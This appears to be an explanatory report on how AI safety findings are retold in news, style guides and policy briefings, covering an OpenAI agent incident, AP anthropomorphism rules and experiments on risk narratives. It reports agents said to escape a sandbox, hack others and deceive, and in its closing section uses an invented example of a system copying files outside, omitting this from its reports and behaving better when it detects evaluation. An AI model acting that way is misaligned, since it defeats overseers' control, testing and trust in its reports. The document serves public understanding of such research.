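These results may overstate how well a mechanistic disclaimer would fare. "This study cannot show that wine causes cancer" directly limits a headline about wine and cancer. "It is a neural network trained to predict text" does not obviously limit the claim "AI hid its intentions", so a journalist short of space has less reason to keep it. AI companies often do the research, publicize it and sell the product, and may have more reason than a university to resist changes to their wording.

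### An incident retold before its explanation

Before OpenAI had published its full explanation of the incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, news reports had said its models had gone "rogue", and a political consultancy was testing the incident as a campaign message.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women on four days in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The consultancy concluded that one story in favour of safety rules worked with all the groups. The story started with current problems, such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to "emerging problems", and ended with future catastrophes. The emerging problem was an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox,' hacking others, and engaging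 in deception". A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing software.

The last session took place on 20 August, six days before OpenAI and the independent investigators published their reports, so the message could not have drawn on OpenAI's explanation. That explanation focuses on how the company trained and tested its agents, while the word "deception" puts the focus on the agents themselves. By the time a company adds a caveat in its final report, others may have settled on their own words for the event.

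Patel shortened his retelling further in a social media post, reproduced by Hurley, which announced that "3 consecutive secret AI civilizations got started, then got wiped out". People who saw only the post saw the word "civilizations" without the essay's account of what the agents had done, or the addendum in which he later defended the word. Seth's post objecting to the claim also spread widely, with 1.3 million views in Hurley's copy. That count does not measure how many people saw both the claim and the objection, or what they believed afterwards.

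### The Associated Press rule

Since 2023, the Associated Press, whose Stylebook is a standard reference for American journalists, has advised against using gendered pronouns for AI systems or language that gives them human characteristics (Meir, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*). It also told journalists to remember that the people who build these systems have their own biases and aims, and to check company representatives' claims about the power of their technology before quoting them.

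In September 2026 the Stylebook repeated the advice more bluntly in a post on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*). Columbia Journalism Review's *AI can’t really “go rogue”* gives the rest of the guidance, which is to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect.

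The column's writer, Anika Collier Navaroli, argues that journalists make the problem worse when they repeat the companies' humanizing language. Sumner and colleagues' results suggest this is likely. Navaroli compares the OpenAI agents to a young relative who got onto a hotel's Wi-Fi by working out that the password was a surname and a room number. Nobody would say that the child had "escaped containment". The comparison shows how much drama such phrases add, but Navaroli then credits the child with "a ton of motivation", the kind of explanation the AP tells journalists not to give for AI.

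Landymore reports three objections from people at AI companies:

- Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements".
- Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind pointed out that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. People often use such language without meaning it literally, he wrote.
- Dean Ball of OpenAI said that AIs "*clearly* think and understand", since they can solve Millennium Problems, which are among the most famous problems in mathematics.

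Rozenshtein's objection is the most persuasive, because the AP could justify its rule about words without its claim about facts. A newspaper could avoid "wants" because readers may understand it in several ways. The four verbs in the post also require different evidence, as the earlier sorting of inferences suggests. Ball's example supports "think" in the sense of solving problems, but it is not evidence about whether a system feels. Shevlin's comparison is weaker. Cinema audiences know that Optimus Prime is invented, but someone who reads that a real model "wanted" to escape cannot tell whether the journalist is reporting a tested goal or using a figure of speech.

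The rest of the Stylebook seems less strict than the post. Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the new edition describes an AI agent as a system designed to act autonomously for a person or institution and advises writers to explain the agent's specific use.

In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 opinion piece, Davis argues that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI. The experiment with matched passages found no reliable effect of that kind, though it could have missed a small one. No study covered here tested the AP's rule on readers or counted how many journalists follow it. Three years after the AP first gave the advice, Navaroli had lost count of the stories about AI agents "going rogue", so the advice has not ended the use of human terms.

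### What accounts of AI risk change

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested material much like what people see when they scan the news. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, people read five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines were about catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits. A control group read none. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed people's ratings:

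| Judgement | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | (not reported) | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | (not reported) | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | (not asked) | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | (not asked) | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

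The headlines raised people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point but did not consistently reduce their worry about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than catastrophe. Statistical significance was adjusted for the large number of tests.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, readers of the catastrophic headlines thought that immediate harms would matter less, though this narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The results section accordingly concludes that there is no "consistent evidence" of distraction, but the title says that the narratives "do not distract". The paper's own title therefore omitted the qualifier before any press officer or journalist was involved. The title is a fair summary, because the larger third experiment did not repeat the result, but someone who reads only the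 title would not know that the experiments had produced different results.

Freire and colleagues repeat the finding without the conflicting result. But they add their own caveat that individuals' worries do not show whether institutions have shifted funding, expertise or attention towards speculative risks.

Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development, but their article reports results only for people's ratings of risks and benefits, so it doesn't show whether greater worry led anyone to want different rules. Their headlines also made different claims, as did the risk-focused articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment, so neither study isolates the effect of human-like wording. Freire and colleagues say that the specific role of such wording in debates about AI risk still needs research.

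A live event may have larger effects on newcomers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people who attended an event at Harvard University. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% gave a higher estimate of the risk afterwards and none gave a lower one. After the event, 96% of respondents agreed to some degree that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a national poll. But the audience had chosen to come, most already agreed, and there was no comparison group. Attendees also became more confident on average, including those whose estimates had not changed. Chen and colleagues' videos also made viewers more confident in their answers. An official's confidence after a briefing is therefore a poor sign that they have understood it.

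### What moves legislators

Results from the public may not apply to policymakers. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents and found that the two groups differed systematically in how they thought AI would affect firms, consumers and workers. An official may also have staff who read the original report, or a professional reason to distrust whoever wrote it.

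Schiff and Schiff (2024) ran the experiment closest to this subject, described in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important as expert information*. They tested how US state legislators respond to different ways of presenting AI, and found narratives as persuasive as expert information. If so, a vivid story about a system that "hid its intentions" might be as persuasive as a technical explanation in the same briefing. But they did not test what legislators infer when one follows the other.

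*When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that narrative messages could undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that such evidence affected legislators' engagement with material about behavioural health differently depending on their party. A caveat that works for one group of legislators might therefore fail for another.

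Legislators seem to use technical information when they receive it. In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) randomly varied which policy research members of a state legislature received. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, a Niskanen Center interview about the work, he says he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and met with about 75 legislators, each of whom heard about four bills chosen at random. Each legislator's positions on those four bills could then be compared with their positions on the other twelve. The interviewer introduces the results as an optimistic account of lawmakers. The briefings came from a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest, so the legislators may have trusted them more than they would trust a document from an AI company.

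None of these experiments gave legislators, officials or their staff an AI finding with and without a disclaimer, or tested whether correcting a human-like description of an AI system changed their decisions.

Some officials may now read summaries written by AI. According to Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026), the consultancy Penta Group surveyed 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. The most common uses were background research (42%) and writing or editing documents such as memos and reports (40%). An AI-written summary is another retelling in which a caveat might disappear before the official sees the briefing.

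### What to put beside the claim

An official who reads about the copied files has to judge who is responsible, how likely the copying is to happen again, and whether the supplier's tests are good enough. Being told that the system was "trained to predict text" doesn't help with any of these judgments. The table gives an example of a sentence that would help, with invented details, and grades the advice.

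| Judgement | What the briefing could say beside the claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | "The supplier gave the system access to outside servers, and nobody was monitoring its transfers." | Conjecture |
| How likely it is to recur | "In tasks that did not mention an evaluation, it copied files in 12 of 40 runs." | Cautious claims: borrowed from health news. Run counts: conjecture |
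| Whether testing suffices | "It copied fewer files when it saw signs of an evaluation, so good results in tests may not hold in daily use." | Conjecture |

The advice on responsibility follows Bender and Inie, who recommend wording that assigns agency to people rather than systems. None of the blame experiments described earlier added a sentence about who controlled access.

Officials can judge how often the behavior might recur much better from the count than from "sometimes". Twelve runs out of 40 is 30%, and with so few runs the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. Even 18% would be too high for a department that handles confidential letters. The limit "in tasks that did not mention an evaluation" is part of the same sentence, so anyone who repeats the sentence in full also repeats the limit.

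A test with no failures can also reassure people more than it should. Suppose the supplier runs 40 more tests and sees no copying. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 7%. A rate of up to 7% therefore remains plausible, and a department that gives the system 1,000 tasks a month could still face about 70 incidents a month. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in daily use, which the laboratory's finding calls into question. Hou and colleagues showed that articles about AI risk can lower readers' confidence in safety testing, but nobody has tested whether a sentence like the one in the table makes that confidence more accurate.

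The briefing can keep the technical explanation as background. Chen and colleagues' work with the machine video suggests that such an explanation may help readers notice contradictions, but they did not test its effect on any of these three judgements.

If officials pass on only one line of the briefing, it will probably be the summary at the top, so the caveats belong there. The summary could say, "In tasks that did not mention an evaluation, the system copied files to an outside server in 12 of 40 runs and left the copying out of its reports." The health-news trial supports putting caveats in the main claim, but nobody has tested this on a briefing about AI.
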